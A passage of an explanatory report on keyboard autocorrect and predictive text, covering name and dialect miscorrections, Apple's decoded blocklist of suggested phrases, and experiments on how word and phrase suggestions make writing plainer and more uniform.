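The campaign also commissioned a survey, in which 41% of UK adults said that autocorrect had changed their name or that software had flagged it as incorrect. The match with the earlier 41% is a coincidence. Among people aged 16 to 24, the figure was 62%. Of those affected, 61% felt negatively about it, and one in ten called the technology racist. Because the question covered both changing and flagging, the answers don't show how often phones replace names. People may also misremember what caused an error. The journalist Dhruti Shah has received messages addressed to "Dirty" and "Dorito", and blames a mixture of autocorrect and hurried typing. In Hyphen's *I’m not a typo, so why does autocorrect keep changing my name?* (2024), a campaigner writes that having people get the name wrong was merely annoying until so much of life moved online,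 when it became harmful.

According to Purpose Awards' *I Am Not A Typo*, Microsoft agreed in December 2025 to change its British dictionaries. The company added hundreds of names and improved the software's ability to recognise likely names that aren't on any list. When the campaign ran its test again, Word marked only 2%. So most of the problem was in the dictionary, and Microsoft could fix it once it decided to. In a post about its work with Elimin8Hate, which collected Asian names that software often flags, Microsoft acknowledges that no dictionary can hold every name.

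The same fix would help a phone keyboard less, because a decoder can still replace a word in its dictionary with a more probable one, as when "mam" becomes "man". Nobody has published a count of how many of the 13,532 names come out unchanged when typed on an iPhone and on Gboard.

### Dialects and smaller languages

Dialect is a harder problem than names, where the right answer is clear, because the software has to determine what counts as a mistake. Researchers distinguish between spelling correction, which repairs accidental errors, and normalization, which turns slang and other non-standard forms into standard ones. According to *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey of the field, there is no agreed definition of a misspelling, and even a word like "labor" or "labour" has no single standard form. A keyboard that changes "mam" to "man" picks a more probable word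 without distinguishing between correction and normalization.

For *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Black Americans and watched them use Google Docs and ChatGPT. Participants said that such tools failed to recognise names common in Black communities and expressions from African American Vernacular English. They found the corrections hurtful and alienating, and some feared the tools would further marginalise their culture. One said "it wasn't built for us". Many also valued the tools for making their writing look more professional.

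The researchers recruited this small group largely through their own networks. Everyone in it already used such tools, so the interviews left out people who had given up on them. The study is also mostly about word processors and writing assistants, although the participants used auto-correction widely. It can't show how often a phone keyboard changes a word of African American English, or whether it changes such words more often than words in other kinds of English.

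For smaller languages, the keyboard may be applying the wrong language. *Writing Across the World's Languages* (van Esch, Sarbar and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google extended Gboard to more than 900 language varieties. Until about 2016, predictive text and auto-correction existed for only about 100. A Dutch keyboard has all the letters needed for Frisian (around 500,000 speakers in the Netherlands) and Limburgish (a million), but its lexicon and language model are Dutch, so it would wrongly correct most words in either language. Many Arabic speakers reported the same problem with their chat messages, which they write in the everyday Arabic of their region, while the keyboard is designed for the formal standard language.

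Van Esch and colleagues found that people usually keep auto-correction on and teach the keyboard their language one word at a time, by reversing its changes and adding words to its dictionary. Others turn off these features and use only the letter keys. They type faster than they would with correction in the wrong language, but more slowly than they could with correction in their own. The researchers give no error rates for either group. They also work for Google, so their account of the problems Gboard has fixed comes from the company that makes it.

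Mixing languages in one message causes the same trouble on a smaller scale. Many students in the 2022 experiment said their keyboards made mistakes when they switched between languages. In the 2020 experiment, someone copying an English phrase typed "probleme", and the software corrected it. That was a misspelling, but in a message to a German friend "Probleme" would be the correct word for "problems". A decoder working only in English gives it almost no probability. It is not known how often bilingual people lose words this way.

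### The same word, again

A keyboard keeps making the same wrong correction until its personal model adapts, because the touches are similar each time and the probabilities are the same. An average of two wrong corrections per thousand words would be a minor nuisance if they were spread evenly among writers. But someone who types a friend's name ten times a day, and spends 5.5 seconds fixing it each time, loses nearly a minute a day to one word.

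Teaching the keyboard is the usual remedy, but what it learns may not carry over to other software. The University of Portsmouth's *Managing autocorrect and spellcheck in Microsoft 365* warns that Microsoft's apps, including Word and Teams, use different combinations of dictionaries and settings, so a change made in one doesn't always apply in the others. Keyboards can also learn words that users don't want suggested. Students with the newest phones in the 2022 experiment complained that their keyboards memorised slang and swear words and then favoured them. Another student couldn't get rid of "wyeth", a surname that meant nothing to them. The complaint was still current in November, when *These Are The 5 Most Annoying Things About iOS 27* (Adorno, 2026) included the "ever-learning keyboard".

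A writer might also give in to the software and choose a different word. Neither the 2019 typing study nor the two controlled experiments could detect this, because participants copied sentences and had no choice of words. The closest evidence is about how people write their words. Van Esch and colleagues met Kanuri speakers around Lake Chad who typed "3" because their keyboards had no "ə", and people who dropped accents because their keyboards lacked them. Indonesians wrote "makan2" for "makan-makan" because the software never predicted the repeated word. Some West Africans wrote their messages by hand and sent photographs of them. All of these people changed how they wrote to suit the software, so it would be surprising if nobody ever changed a word for the same reason.

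Some critics argue that auto-correction is killing dialects. Diggit Magazine's essay *Autocorrect* describes a loop in which software doesn't know a dialect word, so people use it less, so the software never learns it. This is plausible, but the essay offers no measurements. Van Esch and colleagues describe a strong trend in the other direction. Chat apps have led people to write in hundreds of languages that they previously only spoke, often when the keyboard didn't help or made it harder. Keyboards may have slowed this trend, but they evidently didn't stop it.

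### Does it make people worse at spelling?

The worry is that people who never have to correct their own spelling will forget how. The essay in Diggit Magazine cites a 2013 Pew Research Center survey of 2,462 teachers, in which 68% said digital tools made students more likely to take shortcuts and put less effort into their writing, and 46% said the tools made students write too fast and carelessly. The survey recorded teachers' impressions of digital tools in general. It didn't test spelling, and its results can't separate the effects of auto-correction from those of texting or search engines.

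The words that auto-correction fixes give some reason to doubt that it has a large effect on spelling. In the 2020 experiment the most common was "you", which people had typed as "yo", "yu" or "ypu", and the next was "the", typed as "tge" or "tye". These people knew how to spell "the" but hit the wrong key, and fixing that kind of slip takes away no practice in spelling. The risk lies in words like "calander", another error in the log, which the writer may not know how to spell. Auto-correction fixes the word while the writer is already typing the next one, so it may teach them nothing, whereas a red underline at least makes them look at the error.

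To test whether auto-correction erodes spelling, researchers would need to follow two groups for months or years, one with auto-correction and one without, and give both the same spelling test on paper. Without such a study, the claim is a reasonable guess, and it applies to a minority of corrections.

### Writers who need the help most

Without auto-correction, some people would send a message that doesn't say what they meant, or send none at all. A person with dyslexia who types "calander" gets "calendar" without having to stop and think about the spelling. In a 2014 experiment by Hiscox, Leonaviciute and Humby, cited by Diggit Magazine, adults who had learned to compensate for their dyslexia remembered a dictated passage better when software corrected their spelling as they typed, presumably because they had more attention left for the content. The experiment tested memory for someone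 else's words, so it is only indirect evidence about writing one's own. Somerset Council's *Guide to autocorrect and spellcheck* recommends the tools to neurodivergent staff, people who tire easily and those writing in a second language, but this is practical advice without measurements.

Part of the case for predictive text for people with motor impairments is that it can save them more time. By the timings in the simulation Kristensson described, a correct suggestion that saves four letters gains an ordinary typist about 0.6 seconds. If a tremor makes each key press take a full second, the same suggestion gains more than three and a half seconds. Tapping the suggestion would also take longer, which would reduce the gain, but predictive text can still help a slow typist a lot even when it is useless to a fast one.

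Auto-correction should help such a writer too, but it is also more likely to override them. When touches land far from their targets, they give less information about the intended word, so the language model has more influence. In the earlier example, the decoder gave "man" a probability of 77%. If unsteady touches had favoured "mam" by only four to three, instead of six to one, that probability would have been 94%. A high correction threshold wouldn't protect "mam" at that level. People who depend most on correction therefore have the most to gain from a keyboard that has learned the names they use.

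The 2019 study offers some sign that typing aids narrow the gap between strong and weak typists. Slower typists left slightly more errors in their sentences among people who used no aid, but not among those who used auto-correction or predictive text. Palin and colleagues take this to mean that the aids make up for the mistakes of less practised typists. People who never typed in English managed about 26 words a minute in the test, compared with 38 for native speakers, but the researchers didn't report how much auto-correction helped each group.

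Second-language writers are in some ways ideal users of auto-correction. Someone writing a job application in their second language usually wants standard English, which the language model favours, so its corrections bring the text closer to what they mean. When someone texts their mam, the same preference for standard English replaces the right word with a wrong one. Often the same person does both kinds of writing, like the Black Americans who liked the help with professional writing but felt shut out by the corrections to their own English. A keyboard with one correction threshold and one standard of English treats the job application and the text to mam alike.

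## Which words will a keyboard not suggest?

Keyboards wrongly correct names and dialect words because they rely on probabilities, and they make fewer of these mistakes as they learn a writer's habits. The iPhone keyboard leaves out other words because Apple has decided it shouldn't suggest them. Most of the phrases on Apple's gray list are obscene or insulting, or concern drugs, sex or violence. Some are political, including "President Trump", which was on the list for about three years.

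### How Kauffman found the list

In September 2026 Derik Kauffman, an independent researcher, noticed that swipe typing had trouble with "white man" but not "black man". Using two AI coding tools, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, he traced the cause to data in the iPhone's operating system. Reuters first reported the story on 6 November, and The Jerusalem Post also ran the report.

Apple's list holds only a 32-bit fingerprint of each phrase, a number calculated from its words, according to *Phrases excluded from iPhone keyboard suggestions and swipe typing* (2026), a community-written summary of the findings. Nobody can simply turn a fingerprint back into a phrase, but a researcher who knows the formula can calculate the fingerprint of a guess and look for it in Apple's table. Kauffman generated candidate phrases and kept those that matched.

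Some matches are accidents. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a random phrase has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of matching one of the 4,513 English entries. Kauffman found 176 meaningless strings that match by coincidence, and the iPhone blocks those too. Accidental matches are mostly gibberish, so they can't explain a list full of slurs, drug terms and separatist slogans. In *Full list*, Kauffman calls the published lists a lower bound because he left out the entries he couldn't decode.

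Matt Suiche, an engineer at the cybersecurity company Tolmo, recovered the list independently and got a near-perfect match. In the same week, a Norwegian systems administrator found a smaller set of flagged terms, including "al-Qaeda", "Auschwitz" and "Hooters", according to MK in *Apple keyboard's hidden list skips 'dictator Trump'*.

Kauffman conservatively estimates that the lists for all languages block about 100,000 words and phrases, not including Chinese characters. International Business Times' *Apple's iPhone Keyboard Has A Secret Blocklist* (2026) describes these as "entries and variations". One entry can cover several forms of a phrase, so "sleepy Joe" also blocks "sleepier Joe". If all 28 lists were as long as the English one, they would hold about 126,000 entries, but some are far shorter. The Russian list has 637, according to Meduza's *Apple blocked swipe-typing for 100,000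 words and phrases* (2026), and the Hebrew list has six. The 100,000 therefore probably includes many variations counted separately.

### What happens when someone swipes a listed phrase

Before suggesting a word, the keyboard checks the two- to six-word phrase that the word would complete. It can therefore suggest "man" after "red" or "blue" but not after "white". Reuters tried a small number of Kauffman's phrases on an iPhone and found that each was either hard to swipe or missing from the suggestions.

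| Phrase swiped | What the keyboard produced |
|---|---|
| United Ireland | United Iceland (often) |
| Tibetan independence | Tibetan independences (often) |
| white man | white mean |
| Sleepy Joe | Sleepy hope |
| read gay smut | Read gay Smit |
| Dictator Trump | dictator trump |

In these results, the decoder seems to fall back on its next-best guess. Suppose it gives a swipe after "United" a 97% probability of being "Ireland", 2% of being "Iceland" and 1% of being any other word. With "Ireland" removed, "Iceland" has two-thirds of the remaining probability, so the keyboard enters it even though it was originally very unlikely. Tapping out the letters avoids the problem because the keyboard then has the exact letters the writer typed.

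Apple blocks some phrases only as suggestions, so users can still swipe them. Reuters could swipe "dictator Trump," though it appeared without the capital letter, while the suggestion bar offered "dictator trumps" instead. According to Swipeblocked, Apple also blocks only the suggestion for "illegal immigrant" and "make America great again."

Chinese needs a different rule. Many people type it in pinyin, which spells the sounds in Latin letters, and then pick the characters from a row of candidates. If the keyboard hid a listed word, they would have to assemble it one character at a time. Apple's keyboard still shows the word but stops suggesting what comes next once the writer picks it.

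Apple also labels single words. It doesn't suggest words labelled "vulgar" until the user has typed them three times, and it never suggests those labelled "offensive". The students who complained in 2022 that their phones had learned to favour swear words may have been seeing the effect of an earlier version of the rule for vulgar words.

### What is on the list

The English list includes "towel head", "send nudes", "crystal meth" and "school shooting". Few people would want a phone to suggest the first, but any parent or journalist might need the last. Some entries are just odd, such as "Santa isn't real" and "iMessage isn't working". TechRadar's *'A very light-touch form of censorship'* also cites "Australia is a very bad place", which The Guardian had reported.

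Political phrases appear in many languages. The examples below, in translation, come from Swipeblocked, Reuters and, for Russian, Meduza.

| Language | Political phrases on the list |
|---|---|
| Arabic | "Hamas movement", "Israeli aggression", "American occupation" |
| Chinese | "June Fourth" (the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown), "Taiwan independence" |
| French | "immigration too high" |
| Hebrew | "occupied territories" |
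| Hindi | "Modi braggart", "Rahul is Pappu" (a jibe at the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi) |
| Italian | "Crimea is Russian" |
| Punjabi | "Long live Khalistan" (a proposed Sikh state) |
| Russian | "send in troops", "embezzle the budget", "disgraced oligarch" |
| Spanish | "Spanish Gibraltar" |
| Turkish | "Armenian genocide" |

Many of these entries come in opposing pairs. Apple blocks insults to both Modi and Gandhi, both left-wing and right-wing conspiracies, and both "homosexuality is a sin" and "support gays". This looks more like an effort to stay out of politics than to promote a side. The Chinese lists are less balanced. In Simplified characters, the standard script in mainland China, Apple blocks the name of the Kuomintang, Taiwan's Nationalist party, but not that of the Communist Party. In Traditional characters, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, it blocks both. These are selected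 examples, and nobody has published a count of the full lists by political leaning.

Kauffman mainly complains that the contents are inconsistent. Apple blocks "I'm white" but not "I'm black", and "read gay smut" but not "read smut". It blocks "Taiwan is country" but not the grammatical "Taiwan is a country". Reuters reported that "bad boy" caused trouble and "bad girl" didn't, but Swipeblocked shows the reverse. Swipeblocked is more likely to be right because it works from the decoded data.

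Some entries look like the product of a formula. Apple blocks "dictator" before "Trump" and also before Benito, Francisco, Josef and Suharto, as if someone had gone through a list of names. It blocks "illegal" before "immigrant" and "voter", but also before "immunization", which is hard to explain as a judgement about vaccines. Citizen Lab's *Engrave Danger* (2021) found that Apple had apparently copied many keywords from elsewhere, without understanding them, for its filter on text that customers ask it to engrave on products. Ten Chinese names of unclear significance in that filter also appeared on a list used to censor a Chinese company's products. That was a different filter, though, and Swipeblocked warns that an entry's presence does not show why Apple added it.

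The English list has grown from about 1,700 phrases in 2020 to 4,513. Apple changes it through new versions of iOS and through language data that the phone downloads in the background, so a phrase can disappear from someone's suggestions even if they haven't updated iOS. "Zionist propaganda" was the only addition in iOS 27.0. Apple added "President Trump" and "President Bush" in a 2022 update and removed them in iOS 26.3.

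In June 2025 an iPhone owner asked on Apple's support forum why the keyboard never suggested "Trump" after "President", although they typed that name more than any other president's. The top-ranked reply in *How can I manage iPhone predictive text suggestions?* (2025) reported that typing "Trum" at the start of a sentence did bring up "Trump", and noted that "trump" is also an ordinary word. That test couldn't have revealed the cause, because Apple had blocked the phrase "President Trump" but not the name alone. The complaint suggests that a personal model can't outweigh the blocklist, however often someone types the phrase.

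### Why a company would filter suggestions

A language model learns from what people have written, including slurs and abuse, so without a filter it would sometimes suggest them. People tend to treat a suggestion as the company's own words. In February 2025, some iPhone users who dictated the word "racist" briefly saw "Trump" before the phone corrected itself. AllSides' *Apple’s Dictation System Transcribes the Word ‘Racist’ as ‘Trump’* (2025) reports that a TikTok video of the error went viral and that Apple blamed a phonetic overlap between the two words. Google has faced criticism and lawsuits over its autocomplete suggestions, according to MK. Macworld's editor thinks Apple probably filters words to avoid "lawsuits and bad PR".

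Filtering also protects the writer. A misread swipe can put an obscenity into a message to an employer, and Kauffman accepts that Apple has good reason to prevent this.

The correction threshold can help judge how strict a filter should be. If wrongly entering an obscene phrase does 50 times as much harm as correctly entering it does good, the keyboard should enter the phrase only when it is at least 98% sure. Never entering it, however sure the decoder is, treats the possible harm as unlimited. That is easy to defend for a racial slur but much harder for "United Ireland", which would embarrass few people if it appeared by mistake and which someone who swipes it almost certainly means. Apple already has a milder rule for vulgar single words. If it applied that rule to political phrases, the iPhone owner on the forum would have seen "Trump" after typing "President Trump" three times.

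### Caution or censorship

When Reuters asked, Apple didn't comment on the list's size or contents, or explain why it includes political terms. It replied that users can always type the words they want and override any suggestion, and that it designed the keyboard to avoid suggestions that might be inappropriate or offensive. Macworld's editor agrees that this isn't censorship, because people can always type a word letter by letter, but still calls Apple's approach "overreaching".

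Kauffman calls it "a very light-touch form of censorship" that matters because of Apple's scale.

Apple is right that the list bans nothing, and it only slightly slows a writer who knows about it. "Tibetan independence" takes 20 key presses, or about five seconds at the typing speed in Kristensson's simulation. It takes 20 seconds for someone who needs a full second per key and relies on suggestions to avoid tapping, and Apple's reply doesn't address that difference. Being able to override a suggestion also doesn't help when the keyboard never suggests the intended word. A writer can reject "Iceland" without knowing that Apple had blocked "Ireland", so they may swipe the word several more times before tapping it out.

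Calling the list censorship implies that Apple wants to discourage certain opinions, and there is no direct evidence of that. The opposing pairs suggest that it mostly wants to avoid controversy. But avoiding controversy isn't neutral, because people whose ordinary vocabulary is controversial, such as Irish nationalists, Tibetans and Turkish historians of the Armenian genocide, lose more convenience than people who never write about such subjects. Whether that reduces a writer's autonomy depends partly on whether the writer knows about it.

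### What companies disclose

The strongest criticism of Apple is that its list of excluded phrases is secret. A senior counsel at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, saw a case for curbing inflammatory suggestions but told Reuters that the list "should not be secret" and that users should have some ability to customise it. Macworld's editor proposed a setting, on by default, that users could turn off. As of 15 November, Apple's support page for the keyboard listed no such option, according to *Phrases excluded from iPhone keyboard suggestions and swipe typing*.

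Secrecy does little to stop people from getting around the gray list, because anyone can type the letters themselves. Social media moderation rules are different, and companies often keep them vague to prevent workarounds. Apple has a better reason not to publish its list, because every entry would invite demands for an explanation, as "Dictator Trump" already has. It could avoid much of this without publishing a list of slurs by describing the categories it filters and showing a small mark whenever the keyboard skips a word.

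It isn't clear whether other keyboards do the same. Gboard has long had a setting called "Block offensive words", so users can see that a filter exists and turn it off, but they can't tell much from the name about which words Google considers offensive. Google, Microsoft and Samsung don't appear to have published lists of what their keyboards withhold, and nobody seems to have decoded their filters as Kauffman did Apple's, so the attention on Apple isn't evidence that its filter is the strictest.

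No study has measured whether the gray list changes what people write. Suiche said it may have influenced human communication for years, but neither the decoded data nor Reuters' tests can show that. Most entries are phrases few people use often, so "President Trump" would make a better test, because it is common and Apple both blocked and unblocked it. Researchers could compare how often iPhone users wrote the phrase, rather than "Trump" or "the president", before and after each change, using Android users to control for the effect of the news. Any difference would probably be largest among people who swipe to type.

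## Do suggestions change how people write?

The words a keyboard does suggest may also influence writing. In experiments, people wrote slightly plainer sentences when a phone keyboard offered them single words. When a writing assistant offered them phrases or whole sentences, different people's texts became more alike. Almost all of this evidence comes from paid writing tasks, and researchers know much less about ordinary messages.

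### One word at a time

Copying tests can't show whether suggestions change the wording, so Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, asked 109 people to write captions for photographs of scenes such as kite flyers, baseball players and trains. Each person wrote 12 captions, four on each of three versions of a simple phone keyboard. One version never showed suggestions, one always showed three words, and the third showed them only when its language model was confident, which the researchers set to be about half the time.

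The researchers checked every finished caption against the language model, because counting accepted suggestions would not have covered the captions people wrote without any suggestions. They called a word predictable if the keyboard would have suggested it before the writer typed its first letter, whether or not the writer saw the suggestion.

| Keyboard | Words per caption | Predictable words | Unpredictable words | Share predictable |
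|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 14.6 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 55% |
| Suggestions always shown | 13.9 | 8.3 | 5.6 | 61% |
| Suggestions only when confident | 13.4 | 7.5 | 5.8 | 57% |

The clearest effect was that captions had about one fewer unpredictable word (plausible range 0.7 to 1.6) when suggestions were always on. Captions were also about 5% shorter. The small rise in predictable words could have been chance, so the suggestions seem to have led people to leave out unusual words more than to add common ones. Hiding the lower-confidence suggestions did little to prevent this.

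Two captions for the same photograph show the kind of detail that is lost when writing is more predictable. The caption with 44% predictable words mentions that the train is old and brown and that there is a baby blue building by the station. The caption with 62% is "a train pulling into a quaint train station".

Arnold and colleagues offer two explanations. A writer about to type "on a green tennis court" may see "tennis" suggested after "a", tap it, and leave out "green", which shortens the caption. In 69% of the 436 captions that people wrote without suggestions, the keyboard would have offered the word after next at least once. A writer may also swap one word for another, typing "man" instead of "hitter", without shortening the caption. The researchers proposed these explanations after seeing the results, so both are conjectures, but they fit the finding that captions had fewer adjectives,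 especially colours, when suggestions were always on.

People wrote their longest captions on the keyboard that made them type every letter, so a wish to press fewer keys doesn't explain the result on its own. Participants also liked the suggestions. When asked which keyboard had helped most with accuracy, specificity and speed, they gave 206 votes to the one that always showed suggestions and 20 to the one that never did.

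The keyboard's language model was trained only on photo captions, and its top guess for the next word was right 46% of the time. Prediction is harder for an ordinary phone keyboard, which has to handle any subject. Arnold and colleagues don't claim that commercial keyboards have an effect this large, though they expect the influence to grow as predictions improve.

### Why accepting a suggestion moves text toward the average

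Predictive text usually suggests the most probable next words, so someone who accepts a suggestion in place of their own word writes something slightly closer to what most people would have written.

Suppose that 40% of people captioning a baseball photograph would call the person with the bat a "man", 30% a "player", 20% a "batter" and 10% a "hitter". The keyboard suggests "man", and one in five of those who would have written something else accept it. Now 52% write "man", 24% "player", 16% "batter" and 8% "hitter". The chance that two people picked at random use the same word rises from 30% to 36%. These figures are invented, but they show that the effect is hard to notice because every caption is still correct, and nobody reading just one could tell that anything had changed.

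This average is of the text the language model was trained on. A keyboard with a personal model should pull writers partly toward their own past habits, which might make their writing more repetitive but not more like other people's. The caption experiment couldn't test this because its keyboard wasn't personalized.

A suggestion that matches what the writer was going to say only saves time. Suggestions should therefore change what people write when they differ from the writer's habits, and an experiment on gender stereotypes found this pattern.

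### Stereotypes in short stories

Baumler and Daumé (2026), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, had 414 people write short stories on a mock phone keyboard. Of these, 74 saw no suggestions and 340 saw up to three single-word suggestions at a time. Participants continued openings that left a character's gender open, such as "I went to the doctor yesterday". For each story, the researchers instructed the language model that made the suggestions either to follow a stereotype, for example by making the doctor a man, or to go against it. In the wedding stories, the stereotypical choice was a spouse of the opposite sex.

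The table gives the number of stereotypical characters for every one that went against the stereotype.

| Character | No suggestions | Stereotypical suggestions | Anti-stereotypical suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective's partner | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Joe's spouse | 12.0 | 11.2 | 3.0 |
| Sherry's spouse | 5.7 | 8.3 | 1.4 |

Stereotypical suggestions made no statistically significant difference, presumably because most people were already writing about male presidents and male doctors. Anti-stereotypical suggestions had a significant effect on every character except Joe's spouse. But even when every suggestion about gender was anti-stereotypical, stereotypical characters remained more common in all five cases.

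The reason is that writers turned down many of those suggestions. In the detective story, they were significantly less likely to accept a word that would make the partner a woman than one that would make the partner a man. This matters to a company that wants its keyboard to be fair. Women made up 26.3% of American detectives in 2023. Baumler and Daumé estimate that if a keyboard suggested women at that rate, only 17.7% of the detectives in the resulting stories would be women. By their estimate, the keyboard would have to suggest a woman 52.2% of the time for the stories to match the real share.

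These writers had more control than the caption study might suggest, since they rejected words that clashed with the story they had in mind. A suggestion would still have steered a writer who pictured a male doctor but wrote "she" because the word was one tap away, while a writer who hadn't thought about the doctor's gender would have lost little control.

Suggestions also had no effect on the length of the stories. The shortening in the caption experiment may therefore be specific to captions, where a single adjective is easy to drop. But Baumler and Daumé required at least 100 characters per story, which could have hidden a small difference.

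### From single words to phrases

Longer suggestions have more influence. In an experiment from Arnold's 2020 doctoral thesis, *Impacts of Predictive Text on Writing Content*, 20 students wrote restaurant reviews on two keyboards that offered the same next words. One keyboard also previewed the five words that would follow each suggestion. After Arnold excluded reviews that consisted almost entirely of suggestions, 45% of the words written with the preview had come from the suggestion bar, compared with 28% without it. The students didn't type faster with the preview, because reading the phrases took up the time they saved. They more often reported that the phrases had given them ideas, though some found the ideas trite.

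The tone of suggested phrases can also carry over into what people write. In another of Arnold's experiments, 38 people each wrote four restaurant reviews, two with suggestions skewed toward praise and two with suggestions skewed toward criticism. Raters then scored the positive content of each sentence from 0 to 2. Reviews written with the positive suggestions averaged 1.22, and the others 0.98. That gap was about three-quarters as large as the one associated with an extra star in the writer's own rating. The amount of negative content didn't differ, but the "negative" suggestions were still slightly positive on average, so the experiment didn't really test negative suggestions. It also had no reviews written without suggestions. Participants might have guessed that tone mattered, because the researchers asked about it after each review.

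Suggestions may be biased toward positive language even when nobody intends it. Arnold trained a system on equal numbers of one-, two-, three-, four- and five-star reviews, but raters still judged the phrases it suggested at the start of a sentence more positive than the reviewer's own words in 164 of 263 comparisons. Single-word suggestions showed no clear bias. In the experiment with skewed phrases, participants commented more favourably on the positive version, so a company that relied on user satisfaction would have little reason to correct the bias.

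The best-known study to find no effect tested Google's Smart Compose, which completes phrases in Gmail and Google Docs. In *The Unexpected Effects of Google Smart Compose on Open-Ended Writing Tasks*, Cummings, Le and colleagues recruited 119 people to write for 25 minutes on whether luck or hard work matters more for success, and 114 of the essays were usable. The 55 people with Smart Compose wrote 586 words on average, and the 59 without it wrote 596. Sentence length, variety of vocabulary and complexity were almost identical. The people with Smart Compose did use it, and on average they accepted unchanged 32 of the 68 suggestions they saw.

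This is good evidence that Smart Compose doesn't drastically change an essay, but an effect as small as the one on captions could have gone undetected. A 5% cut would be about 30 words, and the essays varied so much in length (241 to 1,245 words) that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 80 fewer words to 60 more. The researchers also assessed each essay separately and didn't measure how similar the essays were to one another, so they could have missed convergence like that in the baseball example. Participants spent only about 12 seconds of the 25 minutes dealing with suggestions, and most of the wording was their own.

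### When the assistant writes half the text

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) studied 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had lived in their own country all their lives. Each wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen 65 of them saw grey completions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever they paused.

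Suggestions supplied 53% of the text in the Indians' essays and 42% in the Americans'. To measure how alike the essays were, the researchers used a program to convert each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, then compared the lists. A score of 1 means two lists match in direction. The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Essays also became more similar within each country.

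The researchers use "Western" to mean closer to what the Americans wrote unaided. With suggestions, the Indians' writing moved 0.22 standard deviations toward that of the unaided Americans, and the Americans' writing moved 0.12 toward that of the unaided Indians. Both shifts are small. The statistical tests treat every pair of essays as independent, although each essay appears in dozens of pairs, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

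Another test supports the conclusion. The researchers trained a program to tell from an essay whether its writer was Indian or American. It was right 90.6% of the time for unaided essays and 83.5% for essays written with suggestions. For the email alone, where nobody needed to mention a festival or a dish, suggestions lowered its accuracy from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the drop, because suggestions reduced grammatical errors by a similar amount in both groups.

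The model's most common suggestions for the email included "finds you well" and "request a two-week", which are stock business phrases and not especially American. The emails may therefore have moved toward the model's default style more than toward the way Americans write. The evidence that suggestions pushed writers toward Western choices is stronger for food and festivals. The assistant's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and always Christmas for festivals. No Indian participants chose sushi without suggestions, and three of 36 chose it with them, but three is too few to prove much.

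Indians also wrote differently about their own culture when they had suggestions. One person writing unaided about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family. A writer with suggestions wrote cheerfully about sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which could describe many holidays. Essays on biryani, a spiced rice dish, similarly lost mentions of regional styles and side dishes and gained "rich flavors". Agarwal and colleagues compared different people's essays, so they can't show that any one writer would have mentioned Laxmi without suggestions.

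Convergence can sometimes benefit writers. With suggestions, the Indian participants' vocabulary became as varied as the Americans', and both groups finished about a third faster. An Indian employee may be happy for a leave request to read like everyone else's but still want an account of Diwali to sound like their own family's.

According to the research review in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a language model improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays were less diverse when people wrote them with an instruction-following model.

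Suggestions can also affect a text when the writer doesn't accept them. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about social media with an assistant that took a side, and interviewed 19 other people while replaying their writing to them. Topics the assistant raised were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for accepted text. Writers often began judging the assistant's ideas before they had worked out their own, but still felt fully in control because they could edit anything. In earlier experiments, such assistants had also shifted people's opinions. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) proposes an interface that encourages writers to reflect as they work.

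An assistant that completes sentences can influence writing differently from a keyboard's suggestion bar. When a keyboard offers "tennis", someone captioning a photo of a green tennis court may leave out "green", but they have already decided to describe the court. When an assistant completes a sentence about social media, its suggestion may determine what point the sentence makes.

### Paid strangers and real messages

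The main objection to these experiments is that the participants had little at stake. Agarwal and colleagues paid $2 for four texts of at least 50 words, so accepting suggestions was a quick way to finish. Baumler and Daumé had to warn 28.5% of the people who saw suggestions that they were relying on them too heavily. Someone writing to a friend has more reason than these participants to care how the message sounds.

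People can write without suggestions when they have a reason to. In *Nonslop* (2026), an online writing game that offered AI word suggestions but penalised players for using them, nearly three-quarters of the submissions contained none. The laboratory results are still useful, though. Participants in the Indian and American study rejected seven of every eight suggestions they saw, and the caption writers could earn a bonus for specific and accurate captions. Plenty of everyday writing is also hurried and routine, and a leave request to a boss may get no more thought than an essay written for a paid study. But experiments lasting half an hour can't show what years of use do. People might learn to ignore suggestions, or come to trust them and accept more.

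*Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) compared email replies written on phones with no AI, with AI help for individual sentences, and with AI that generated the whole message. Replies were 27% longer with sentence-level help and 77% longer with whole-message generation than without AI. They had fewer errors but were less diverse, especially when the AI generated everything. Suggestions can therefore make writing longer or shorter. Single-word suggestions can lead a writer to leave out a detail, while a generated message adds sentences the writer might not have bothered to write.

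Some uniformity was part of the design of ready-made replies. *Who Wrote this?* (2022) describes Google's Smart Reply as choosing from a fairly small list that people had approved in advance. Smart Reply's developers also filtered emotional statements, because early versions were too affectionate. Newer tools that imitate the user's own style might reduce this sameness, but they can only imitate what the user has already written.

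The largest field trial, reported in Dillon (2025), *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, provides little evidence about wording. Microsoft gave randomly chosen workers at 66 companies its Copilot assistant, which can summarise emails and help write them. Over six months, those who used it in more than half the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a drop of 31%. The researchers didn't see the content of anyone's work, so they can't say whether the emails became more alike. The time saved may have come as much from reading summaries as from help with writing.

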